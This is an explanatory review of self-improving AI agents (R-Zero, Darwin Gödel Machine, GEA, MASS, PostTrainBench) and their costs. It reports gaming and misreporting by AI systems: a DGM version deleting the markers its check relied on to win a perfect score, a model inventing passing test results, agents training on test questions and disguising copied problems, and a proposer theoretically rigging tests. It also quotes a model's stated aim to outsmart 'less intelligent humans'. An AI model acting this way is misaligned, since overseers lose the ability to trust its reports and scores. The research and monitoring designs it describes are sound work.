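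One cause is that R-Zero's labels, the answers it treats as correct, become less accurate as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the answer key. The first-round solver scored 59 percent on the first round's questions, 53 percent on the second's and 47 percent on the third's, so the proposer was making the questions harder. Over the same rounds, the accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 79 to 69 and then 63 percent. With Google's Gemini as the answer key, label accuracy fell from 71 to 56, 49 and then 42 percent.

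Bad labels only partly explain when the gains stop. The 0.6B model started to get worse when about 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until fewer than 50 percent were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also makes a model's outputs less varied and amplifies its biases. Their penalty for similar questions seems to help, since removing it cut the 4B model's math average from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty measures shared wording, so a proposer could avoid it by writing the same kind of problem in different words.

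R-Zero also did worse when a single model played both roles. That version peaked after one round, and by round three only a third of its labels were correct, compared with about half when the roles had separate weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that the shared model becomes overconfident about its own questions. Absolute Zero and SSR also share weights between the roles, but they check answers by running code, so sharing may be harmful mainly when the model also produces the labels.

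An agent that writes its own tasks can make them too similar, even when solutions are graded reliably. When Wei and colleagues just asked their agent to insert bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned little from them. Telling the agent to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversals of past changes worked best, but people wrote those instructions. The solver also improved less when it trained on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs than when the agent kept producing new ones.

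Wei and colleagues also show that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn the maximum expected reward while the solver learned nothing. It could write a test that fails at random, with the odds set to produce the ideal success rate. Banning randomness wouldn't prevent this, because the test could pass or fail the solver's code based on a number calculated from the code's text. Even without rigging tests, a proposer could set only long multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improved. The success rate would stay ideal while the solver learned little beyond multiplication.

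These strategies are theoretical, and a proposer might never find them. Still, they are a serious problem for the comparison with AlphaZero, because a player that fully exploits the rules of chess becomes very good at chess, while a proposer that fully exploits its reward makes the training useless. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and its tasks close to real data, and stopping training before the proposer finds such strategies. That advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the hope of a loop that can run indefinitely without people.

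During Absolute Zero training, the Llama model sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues don't establish why, but they conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

### When a model checks better than it answers

A model can learn from its own answers only if something separates the better ones from the worse ones. If the model does this itself, it has to be better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap, which Song and colleagues studied in 2024 as a limit on self-improvement. For questions with a single right answer, a simple version is

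gap = accuracy of the answers the check selects − accuracy of the model's answers on average

If the gap is zero, the selected answers are no better than the rest, so training on them can't be expected to make the model more accurate.

Huang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much more accurate the solver's majority vote is than its single answers in R-Zero, which labels each round's questions with the solver from the previous round. On the first round's questions, that solver was right 48 percent of the time and its majority vote 79 percent, a gap of 31 points. The gap was 16 points in the second round and 18 in the third. With only 200 questions per round, the difference between 16 and 18 means little, but the drop after the first round is large and comes just as the gains slow down.

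Training on a majority vote also tends to close the gap in accuracy between the vote and a single attempt. Suppose a solver gives the right answer 50 percent of the time and its wrong answers vary. The vote will usually be right, and training on it makes the solver give that answer more often. Once the solver gives the same answer every time, the vote is no more accurate than a single attempt. New questions can reopen the gap, but only if the solver's most common answer is still usually right, which is less likely on harder questions.

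This limit is much weaker when something outside the model checks the answers. A Python interpreter stays accurate as programs get harder for the solver to follow, and the result of a software test doesn't depend on how the solver rates its own repair. The results are consistent with this. On tasks like those they practiced, the 7B and 14B Absolute Zero models kept improving beyond 200 training steps, and SSR improved throughout its 150 steps, while R-Zero's 4B solver peaked after 45 steps. The comparison is rough because the systems use different models and their steps differ in size.

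The limit can also rise if the check improves. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained the judge along with the solver and report gains through at least ten rounds, while the systems they compared it with, including R-Zero, got worse after two. The generation-verification gap is therefore best understood as a limit on what a solver can learn from a particular check, rather than a permanent ceiling on self-improvement.

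### Adding documents and a few human examples

Several researchers have responded to these failures by bringing in material from outside the model. SPICE (2025) bases self-play on a collection of documents, which can supply facts the model doesn't know. Wei and colleagues report that SPICE improves general reasoning and outperforms methods without such a source. They make the same argument for SSR, that because the agent starts from real projects, it can encounter designs and mistakes it would not have thought of. Documents address the shortage of new material, but the proposer can still choose the same kind of question every time.

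*Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) tackles that problem by expanding the range of tasks as the agent learns. An airline service agent might fail at refunds and flight changes because it makes arithmetic errors or performs the steps in the wrong order. More refund tasks may not help if none of them target those weaknesses. The system looks for patterns in the failures and adds new features, such as the order of steps, to the list that its task writers can vary. With Claude Opus 4.5 generating the training tasks, an agent based on Qwen3-8B completed 70.9 percent of test tasks after the first round and 77.8 percent at the end. Other models write the tasks and demonstrate successful solutions, so this isn't self-play, but it shows that an agent can benefit from a wider range of tasks as well as harder ones.

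R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), adds a small amount of human data. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt contains zero to five freshly sampled human examples, so the total number used can be much larger than five. The examples keep the questions from drifting, and the prompts without examples leave room for exploration. The solver then attempts each question several times and trains on those where its uncertainty is in the middle range.

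In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training a model with R-Zero on tasks it wrote itself worked about as well as training it on human-labeled math problems, and using both worked best. Their 4B model reached a math average of 49.1 with R-Zero alone and 49.0 with the human-labeled problems alone, though another of their tables implies 50.6 for the latter. It reached 51.3 when they used R-Zero first and the human-labeled problems afterward. The 8B model reached 53.6 with R-Zero, 53.2 with human data and 56.8 with both. Mixing human problems into R-Zero's own training data also helped, but less than using them afterward.

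## Letting an agent rewrite its own program

An agent can also rewrite the program around its model without changing the model's weights, which takes no training compute. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have needed a proof that an edit would help before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system, the DGM, edits its program and then attempts a set of programming tasks to test whether the edit helped.

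Zhang and colleagues chose a coding agent because editing its own program is itself a programming task. An agent that gets better at repairing other people's software should also get better at repairing itself. They call this a key assumption, and without it the DGM would be an ordinary search for a better coding tool.

### One round of the loop

The DGM starts from a single, deliberately simple agent. A language model receives a description of a problem and has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool can only display or overwrite a whole file, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to change one line.

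In each round, the DGM picks a parent from its archive of earlier versions. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's program and the record of a task the parent failed, including the parent's attempted repair and the test results. o1 then proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own program, and the edited copy becomes a new version.

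o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests, which the agent itself never sees while it works on a task. An edit could therefore smuggle in answers. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and edits for this and found no sign of it.

Testing happens in stages, so that bad versions use up little time. Even so, a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. A new version first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A version that solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks among the best two so far goes on to another 140. Testing on Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 exercises in six programming languages, has only two stages, of 10 and 50 tasks.

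A version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, only 51 percent of the new versions met that standard.

### Choosing a parent

The DGM draws parents at random, but not with equal chances. Each version gets a weight

w = s × 1/(1 + n), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

Here α is the share of tasks the version solved and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. The first factor rises with α, most steeply around 0.5, and the second falls as n rises. A version's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only versions that solved every task are excluded.

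Suppose one version scored 0.5 and has four working offspring, while another scored 0.4 and has none. For the stronger version, s is 0.5 and the bonus is 1/5, so its weight is 0.10. For the weaker one, s is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and the bonus is 1, so its weight is 0.27. The DGM is therefore 2.7 times as likely to pick the weaker version. Even with only one working offspring, the stronger version would have the lower weight, because its weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

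Spending effort on weaker versions can help because a change that lowers the score now may make a better one possible later. This happened in the SWE-bench run, where two ancestors of the best version, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored lower than their own parents.

### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each benchmark, with one new version per round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0 percent for the starting agent to 50.0 percent for the best version. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that had guided the search, it rose more, from 14 to 38 percent, as one would expect since those tasks were also used to choose the best version.

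The SWE-bench score comes from 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all from three of its twelve Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy). On the same tasks, OpenHands, a scaffold that people designed for general programming work, scored 51.0 percent with the same model. So the model could already solve half of these tasks with good tools, and the DGM started by giving it poor ones. The DGM then reached nearly the same score on its own, which is an achievement in automation, but it did not get better performance from the model than human engineers had.

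The edits are sensible and fairly ordinary. The most fruitful one came in version 24, which many later versions descend from. It let the agent replace a specific piece of text in a file, with the replacement failing if the text was missing or occurred more than once. Another edit let the agent view only selected lines. The best SWE-bench version also checks that a repair changes something other than test files, and tries again if it doesn't. It makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose between them. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, reports in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the DGM also added a history of what it had tried and why that had failed.

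### What the archive and the self-editing contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the DGM changed or removed. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50-task subset.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best version so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
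| No archive, latest working version is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without the archive, the DGM barely improved, because each new version had to build on the previous one, including any bad edits. Keeping the archive but always choosing the best version produced about two-thirds of the full system's gain.

When the simple starting agent made every edit, and so never benefited from the improvements, the search still achieved about three-fifths of the full DGM's gain, so most of the improvement came from trying many edits and keeping the good ones. The remaining two-fifths supports the key assumption. So does the share of new versions that could still edit code, which was 51 percent in the full DGM but only 33 percent when the starting agent did the editing.

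These shares are rough because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system's ten-point lead over the run without self-editing is much larger than that deviation, but the weaker systems' scores may vary more.

There is better evidence that the basic result can be reproduced. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, ran the DGM's starting agent and got the same 14.2 percent on Polyglot. They then changed the search so that a model compares the programs of two versions and guesses which is better. This lets promising versions become parents before their test results arrive. After 30 rounds their best version scored 35.1 percent, and three further runs gave between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. They used a different model to make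 the edits because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer current.

Even in the full DGM, the agent can't change everything that determines its progress. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule for picking parents fixed, and they used o1 for the diagnosis. They didn't let the agent change these parts because of the computation it would take. Other researchers have since redesigned the parent-picking rule by hand, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores a parent by how well its descendants do.

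### Whether the edits help elsewhere

If the edits suited only one model or one set of tasks, the agent would have learned little about programming. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the best version from each run and tested it in settings the search had not used.

| Search ran on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
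| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

They conclude that the improvements are general, which fits the SWE-bench run but not the Polyglot run. The SWE-bench run's best version did nearly as well on Polyglot as the version evolved there. With either Claude model, the Polyglot run's best version solved only about three more of the 225 exercises than the starting agent did, and its gain on SWE-bench is small enough to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the Polyglot search mainly fixed difficulties that o3-mini had with the starting tools.

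Transfer between programming languages worked better. In another run, the search used only the Python exercises in Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as an agent whose search had included all the languages.

### Sharing experience between branches

In the DGM, a version inherits only from its own ancestors. If one branch invents a good search tool and another finds a better way to run tests, no version will have both unless one branch also comes up with the other's improvement. GEA, the system in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), removes this restriction by picking two parents in each round and pooling their experience. Each parent contributes the edits that produced it, its attempted solution to a task it failed, the full record of that attempt and the test result. A model reads the pool and writes suggestions for each parent.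 Both parents then edit their own programs, producing two new versions that can each adopt what the other branch had learned.

GEA takes the two versions with the highest value of

score = α × √novelty

To measure novelty, it records the tasks each version solved as a list of ones and zeros. The distance between two lists is 0 if the versions solved the same tasks and 1 if they solved none in common. A version's novelty is its average distance from the four versions closest to it. Because the score uses the square root of novelty, a version with half the success rate needs four times the novelty to score the same, so performance counts for more than novelty.

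Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of the DGM, using the same newer models for both and letting each system produce 60 new versions on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot. GEA's best version scored 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the DGM's scored 56.7 percent. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 percent. GEA started at 20.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 38.2 percent on Polyglot, but its gains are hard to interpret because the team switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 during each run. The comparison with the DGM is more informative because the DGM's runs included the same switch.

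Even so, the two SWE-bench scores don't seem to come from the same test. A score of 71.0 percent matches 355 of 500 tasks, and a single attempt at each of 60 tasks can't produce it. The 56.7 percent score matches 34 of 60 tasks but no whole number out of 500. With 60 tasks, the standard error is more than six points, so the true lead could be much smaller or larger than 14 points.

The tools in the best versions are more direct evidence that sharing works. Weng and colleagues identified nine useful tools that appeared during the SWE-bench runs. GEA's best version had eight of them. The DGM's best version had only five, although other branches of the DGM had found the remaining four. GEA's best version drew on 17 earlier versions, compared with nine for the DGM's.

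They also put bugs into an agent's program by hand and counted the rounds it took to repair itself. GEA needed 1.4 rounds on average over five trials, and the DGM needed 5. The test's design favors GEA, because the faulty agent shared its pool with a closely related one that still worked.

GEA's best version beat the starting agent with every GPT and Claude model the team tried, and the team concludes that the edits improve tools and workflow rather than exploit one model's quirks. But an edit that works with any model can still suit only one benchmark. All three top versions contain an edit labeled "docutils_debug", which Weng and colleagues credit with ten points. Docutils is a library that the documentation program Sphinx needs to run. Half of the 50 tasks that guided the SWE-bench search come from Sphinx, but the programmer Willison counted only 44 Sphinx tasks among the 500 in the whole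 benchmark.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, tested how much sharing between branches helps a self-editing agent. In their system, an edit can draw on one agent's record across several tasks, or on a comparison with another branch's attempt at the same task. With Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent. Without the comparisons between branches, it reached only 74.6 percent. With neither source of evidence, it reached 77.9 percent, slightly more than with the first source alone, so single runs evidently vary by at least a few points, but the drop of nearly 19 points from removing the comparisons is still too large to dismiss.

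### The version that removed the markers

An agent that can rewrite its program can also rewrite the parts that people use to check on it. This happened when Zhang and colleagues tried to use the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a very long record to read, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text, for example reporting that all the tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI describes how the invented result became part of the record and the agent later took it as proof that its code worked.

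The team replaced the coding score with one for genuine tool use. Whenever the agent used a tool, its program added special markers to the record. If those markers also appeared in text the model wrote itself, the model must have been imitating a tool. A version's score was its average over three tasks, with up to 2 points for a record that showed real tool use throughout and no imitation.

In a run of 150 rounds, version 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved how the program recorded tool use and had tried measures such as deleting invented results from the text. Version 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had removed the markers from its program despite instructions not to change them. The check could therefore no longer find any imitation, although the fault remained.

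By score alone, version 114 was the best agent in the archive. The team caught the cheating because the DGM stores the edit that produced each version, so they could see which lines the edit behind the perfect score had removed. They had also hidden the checking code from the agent while it edited itself, and found that cheating was more common when the agent could see that code. Hiding it did not prevent the cheating here, because the markers were in the agent's own program.

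Zhang and colleagues cite this case as a reason not to trust a measure once a system is optimizing for it. They recommend keeping a traceable history of edits, and suggest that future systems might include a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. From the start, they also ran the agents in isolated containers with time limits and restricted network access. They warn users in the notes to the published *Darwin Gödel Machine* code that programs written by the model may still behave destructively.

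A more basic remedy would be to record tool use outside the program the agent is allowed to edit. Reading the edits works well when a suspicious version is two short changes away from the starting version. It would be much harder with GEA, which had added 9,663 lines of code by the time it reached 71.0 percent on SWE-bench.

### Where coding agents stand in late 2026

The DGM's scores date from spring 2025, and the model behind its SWE-bench result came out in October 2024. Newer models have since beaten that result with very little scaffolding. Willison lists Claude 4.5 Opus at 76.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified in a comparison where every model gets only a command line. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0 percent, according to R&D World's (2026) table of developer-reported scores. Two newer models followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos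 5.2* (2026) says they helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Editing the scaffold still helps newer models, but the gain depends heavily on how much there is to fix in the starting scaffold. The small Qwen model that Liu and colleagues used solved 68.3 percent of 60 SWE-bench tasks before any editing, well above the DGM's final score, and 78.3 percent afterward. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) started from a scaffold that already ran tests and retried once. They repeated the search twelve times and scored the results on held-out tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their best method raised the average Polyglot score from 57.4 to 65.2 percent, a gain of 7.8 points compared with GEA's 50.

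Zhang and colleagues accept that better models need less scaffolding on current benchmarks, but expect external memory, advanced tools and parallel workflows to remain essential for harder work. An agent may not need a long search to acquire such tools. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

Harder tasks are readily available. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from real businesses, using problems that the businesses' own engineers work on, such as billing and tax calculations. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 38.8 percent in September 2026. Two months later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its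 employees. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, too few to rank agents precisely, but it leaves a self-editing agent far more room to improve than SWE-bench Verified now does.

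## Counting what was saved in human data and compute

Self-improving agents make economic sense only if human data is scarce or expensive, an agent's own experience can replace it, and producing and checking that experience costs less than the data it replaces. The third condition is the hardest to assess because few researchers publish the full cost of a run.

### Whether the three premises hold

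Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong agent, and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. The argument about running out works best for text that already exists. Agents also train on tasks that come with a working environment and a test of success, and developers can always pay people to write more of them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, note that experts still write such tasks or maintain the software that generates them, and that every new domain needs its own experts. The expense of this data is therefore a better argument for the first premise than a shortage is. But for companies that train their own large models, compute probably costs more than data, so they would still face most of their costs if data were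 free.

Silver and Sutton's best example for the second premise is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. They also argue that an agent trained on human ratings can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. A reward that measures actual results doesn't have this problem.

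However, AlphaProof started from human proofs, and its experience multiplied them but did not replace them. It also had a formal proof system to check its work, which most kinds of work lack. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents mastered games such as Go and StarCraft but not problems with less clearly defined goals. They expect real-world measurements to help, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or resting heart rate for a health agent. These signals are plentiful, but they can take months to arrive, and many things besides the agent's advice affect them.

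The argument for the third premise is that human work scales badly. An expert needs roughly a hundred times as long to write a hundred tasks as to write one, while a test or simulator can check any number of attempts using only the compute needed to run it. Sometimes that is a lot of compute. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nuclear fusion, where a single plasma study can take more than 120 million CPU-hours. An agent also discards much of what it produces. R-Zero's solver, for example, writes 80,000 answers in each round, and the system then drops many of the questions. A fair comparison is therefore between the cost of human data and the cost of a *usable* piece of experience.

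### Drawing up the account

The table lists what a self-improving agent can save and what it costs. All the dollar figures in it are invented.

| Item | Symbol | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Saved: human data no longer needed | D | $60,000 |
| Saved: training runs no longer needed | T | $20,000 |
| Spent: human input that remains | H | $10,000 |
| Spent: generating new versions | G | $15,000 |
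| Spent: scoring them | V | $25,000 |
| Spent: extra inference per later task | e | $0.20 |

After n later tasks, the net saving is

D + T − H − G − V − n·e

If the agent starts with a saving but costs more to run on each task, the saving runs out after

n* = (D + T − H − G − V) / e

In the example, the company starts $30,000 ahead. Its improved agent makes several attempts at each task, which adds 20 cents to the cost per task and uses up the saving after 150,000 tasks. At a thousand tasks a day, that takes five months. If the extra cost were 2 cents, the saving would last for 1.5 million tasks. An improved agent can also be cheaper to run, which makes e negative. Any initial saving then grows with use. If the company started with a loss instead, n* is the number of tasks needed to recover it.

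This formula assumes that both agents do equally good work. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, allow for differences in quality by comparing the cost of each correct answer. They studied a model that writes and tests designs for other agents, a search much like the DGM's except that the model doesn't edit itself. Suppose the search costs C₀, the best human-designed agent costs c per question and answers a share a correctly, and the new agent costs c′ and answers a share a′ correctly. The new agent gives cheaper correct answers once

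n > C₀ / (c·a′/a − c′)

This can only happen if accuracy rises by a larger proportion than running cost. El and colleagues found that the best of three search methods broke even at about 15,000 questions on two benchmarks, DROP (reading comprehension) and MMLU (general knowledge). On the other two benchmarks, the search did not break even at any number of questions. Accuracy on one of these, MGSM (math problems in several languages), rose from 38.4 to 51.8 percent, a relative gain of 35 percent. The new agent must therefore have cost at least about a third more per question.

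Automatically designed agents don't always take more compute to run. In *MetaAgent* (2025), they used extra tokens during design but fewer per task afterward than MetaGPT, a system designed by people. The test covered only eleven tasks, but it shows that e can be positive or negative.

### What a search costs

One 80-round run of the DGM on SWE-bench cost around $22,000 in model use, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*. That is $275 for each new version, or about $540 for each one that could still edit code. Most of the work was testing, and the first two stages alone took roughly 2,850 attempts at tasks, or about 36 for each new version.

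The run used no training compute, but it's hard to say what it saved. OpenHands already scored as well with the same model, so a company that could have used OpenHands would have spent $22,000 for the same score. The run saves money only for someone who would otherwise have paid engineers to build a scaffold from scratch. They would also have to recover the cost quickly, because newer models soon beat the DGM's score with very simple scaffolds. A run that needs 150,000 tasks to break even loses money if a better model makes the improvement redundant after 50,000.

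Searches can be far cheaper when the tasks are short. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports about $15 for a complete run of 30 self-improvements on the four benchmarks that El and colleagues used, compared with $300 for an earlier method, Meta Agent Search. Most of the $15 paid for the agent to repeatedly reread the growing record of its own history.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the DGM, reports better results on software tasks than earlier self-editing agents, with fewer CPU-hours. CPU-hours mainly reflect the machines that run the agents' programs and tests, whereas the DGM's reported cost was for model use, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues ran the search with the small model GPT-5-mini and then gave the finished scaffold to the larger GPT-5. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues, the scaffold matched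 the best officially checked ones built by people. If scaffolds transfer this well, developers can pay small-model prices for the thousands of attempts that a search needs.

### MASS and the number of training tokens

Lee and colleagues measured efficiency more directly than most. In their method, MASS, a single open model, Qwen3.6-27B, does research-programming tasks, judges the results, and rewrites the instructions for the next attempt. The instructions describe a team in which one copy of the model delegates work to others, each with a role and rules for what it must report back. Once the model has found a good team for each task, it trains on records of those teams at work, with the team instructions removed from the delegating copy's prompt. The trained model then repeats the process.

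After two of these cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's on four research benchmarks. This ratio can rise because the model scores higher or because it writes less, and both count as savings on later tasks. On MLR-Bench, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On DSBench, it rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, well within the variation between runs, so nearly all of the gain there came from using fewer tokens. The gains may not extend far beyond research work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command line, the score fell from 37.3 to 35.2, a drop about the size of the variation between runs.

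MASS also needed fewer training tokens than a single-agent method. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared each trained model's work with the original model's. After one cycle, they preferred the MASS model's work in 68.3 percent of comparisons, and it had processed 28.8 million training tokens. A model trained on records of a single agent won 64.0 percent after processing 42 million. MASS had an advantage, though, because its model trained on eight tasks and the other on four. In a closer comparison, with 17 records of each kind, the model trained on team records still scored 8.3 points higher than Lee and colleagues' estimate for training on the same number of single-agent tokens.

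MASS trained on 119 team records and the other model on 290 single-agent records. A team record takes about 2.4 times as many tokens to generate as a single-agent one, so the two sets took about the same number of tokens to generate. MASS processed 31 percent fewer tokens in training but probably saved none in generating the records.

The first cycle's training run took six H100 GPUs about 19 hours. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) assume in *PostTrainBench* that an H100 rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour, which would put the run at $285 to $342. Lee and colleagues note that the figure excludes the search for good teams, the collection of records and the evaluation. Those could easily cost more than the training, because the model had to do each task about ten times during the search and another 18 times to produce records, and each attempt means writing and running a small research project.

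### What "zero data" leaves out

Ren and colleagues describe the field's main goal as improvement from experience "with minimal or even no human input". The full title of *Absolute Zero* includes the phrase "zero data", which in practice refers to one stage of training. All the systems below started with a model trained on human text and used prompts written by people. The table lists what else they needed.

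| System | Other inputs |
|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Three types of task, one starting program, a Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | Rules for voting on answers and for discarding questions |
| SSR | Real software projects with their tests, instructions for planting bugs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark tasks and tests, a starting agent, a rule for choosing parents |
| MASS | Tasks written by GPT-5.5, rules for how a team must work |

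These inputs differ a lot in price. Absolute Zero's starting program is trivial, and its interpreter is free. The software projects and tests behind SSR took programmers years to write, although SSR's developers didn't have to pay for that work. MASS uses a stronger model, GPT-5.5, instead of people to write its tasks, so it still depends on whatever human data GPT-5.5 was trained on.

Anyone who wants to stop a self-improvement run at the right moment needs some benchmark questions whose answers come from outside the loop. When R-Zero's 4B model got worse in its fourth round, its own majority votes were a poor guide. These benchmarks are easy to overlook when counting human data because they seem to matter only at the end.

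### Whether agents can write the training tasks

Luo and colleagues tested whether an agent could do the job of the people who write training tasks. The model they wanted to improve was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which first attempted 24 existing tasks six times each. For each of these tasks, the agent read the original and the records of the six attempts. It then had 45 minutes to write a new task that would bring out the same behavior, especially the mistakes. The score for each new task is

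score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight serious defects, such as a test that never checks the answer or a plot that only renames things in the original, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality depends on what share of the targeted behaviors the new task brings out, with full marks for about 60 percent.

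None of the five agents averaged more than 0.184 out of 1. They were good at aiming tasks at the right behaviors but bad at judging difficulty, and only 15 to 25 percent of their tasks fell in the required range. DeepSeek, the only agent that wrote tasks for itself, scored lowest, at 0.097. Twelve of its tasks had the right difficulty, but seven of those failed the gate. Luo and colleagues explain that the easiest way to get the difficulty right is to stay close to the original, and the gate rejects tasks that stay too close.

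A usable task cost $4.81 to $27.69 in model use, depending on the agent, and took three to seven hours of agent time. Ten thousand usable tasks from Kimi K3, the agent with the highest score, would cost about $119,000. Experts may well charge more, but Luo and colleagues compared costs only among agents, so their comparison doesn't show whether the third premise is true.

They also gave Kimi K3 three hours per task instead of 45 minutes. Its score rose to 0.541, and the cost of a usable task barely changed, from $11.88 to $12.62. They conclude that a longer time limit produces more tasks at roughly the same cost per task. But these costs exclude the agent's trial runs of DeepSeek, which it uses to find out whether a draft is too easy or too hard. Since the improvement came mainly from better-chosen difficulty, the true cost per usable task probably rose by more than 74 cents.

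### Whether agents can run the training

Rank and colleagues gave agents a larger part of the job. *Post-training* is the stage that turns a model that can only continue text into a useful assistant. In PostTrainBench, an agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It must find or create the data, write the training code and hand in a trained model. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. The agents train a different model from the one they run on, so PostTrainBench tests a step that self-improvement would need, but not self-improvement itself.

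In March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, and the models it trained had a weighted average score of 23.2 percent. The base models scored 7.5 percent, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1 percent. Putting a few worked examples in the base models' prompts raised their score to 18.1 percent, so about two-thirds of the agent's gain was possible without training. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail these tests because they give answers in the wrong format, which is easy to fix.

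A full set of 28 runs with Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in model use and up to $840 for the GPU, or at most about $57 per trained model. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, and it has to produce a model that is good at many things, whereas the agents trained for one benchmark at a time. Training for a single benchmark helps explain a few narrow wins. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls tools correctly, while Google's own version scored 67 percent.

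That win deserves some suspicion, because the same agent used BFCL's test questions as training data with three of the four base models. The questions were in a file labeled "train", so this may have been a mistake, but other cases were clearly deliberate. Opus 4.6 once copied test problems and changed the function names, which hid where the problems came from. Rank and colleagues use a model to look for cheating and give any run it flags the base model's score. It flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, though they warn that this check can make mistakes. Even if an agent needs few resources to train a model, auditing what it did takes additional resources.

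Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 percent for its own system, which runs on the open model GLM-5.2. The gap to the official models has shrunk from 28 points to 12 in eight months. GLM-5.2 scored only 31.7 percent in Claude Code, a general-purpose scaffold.

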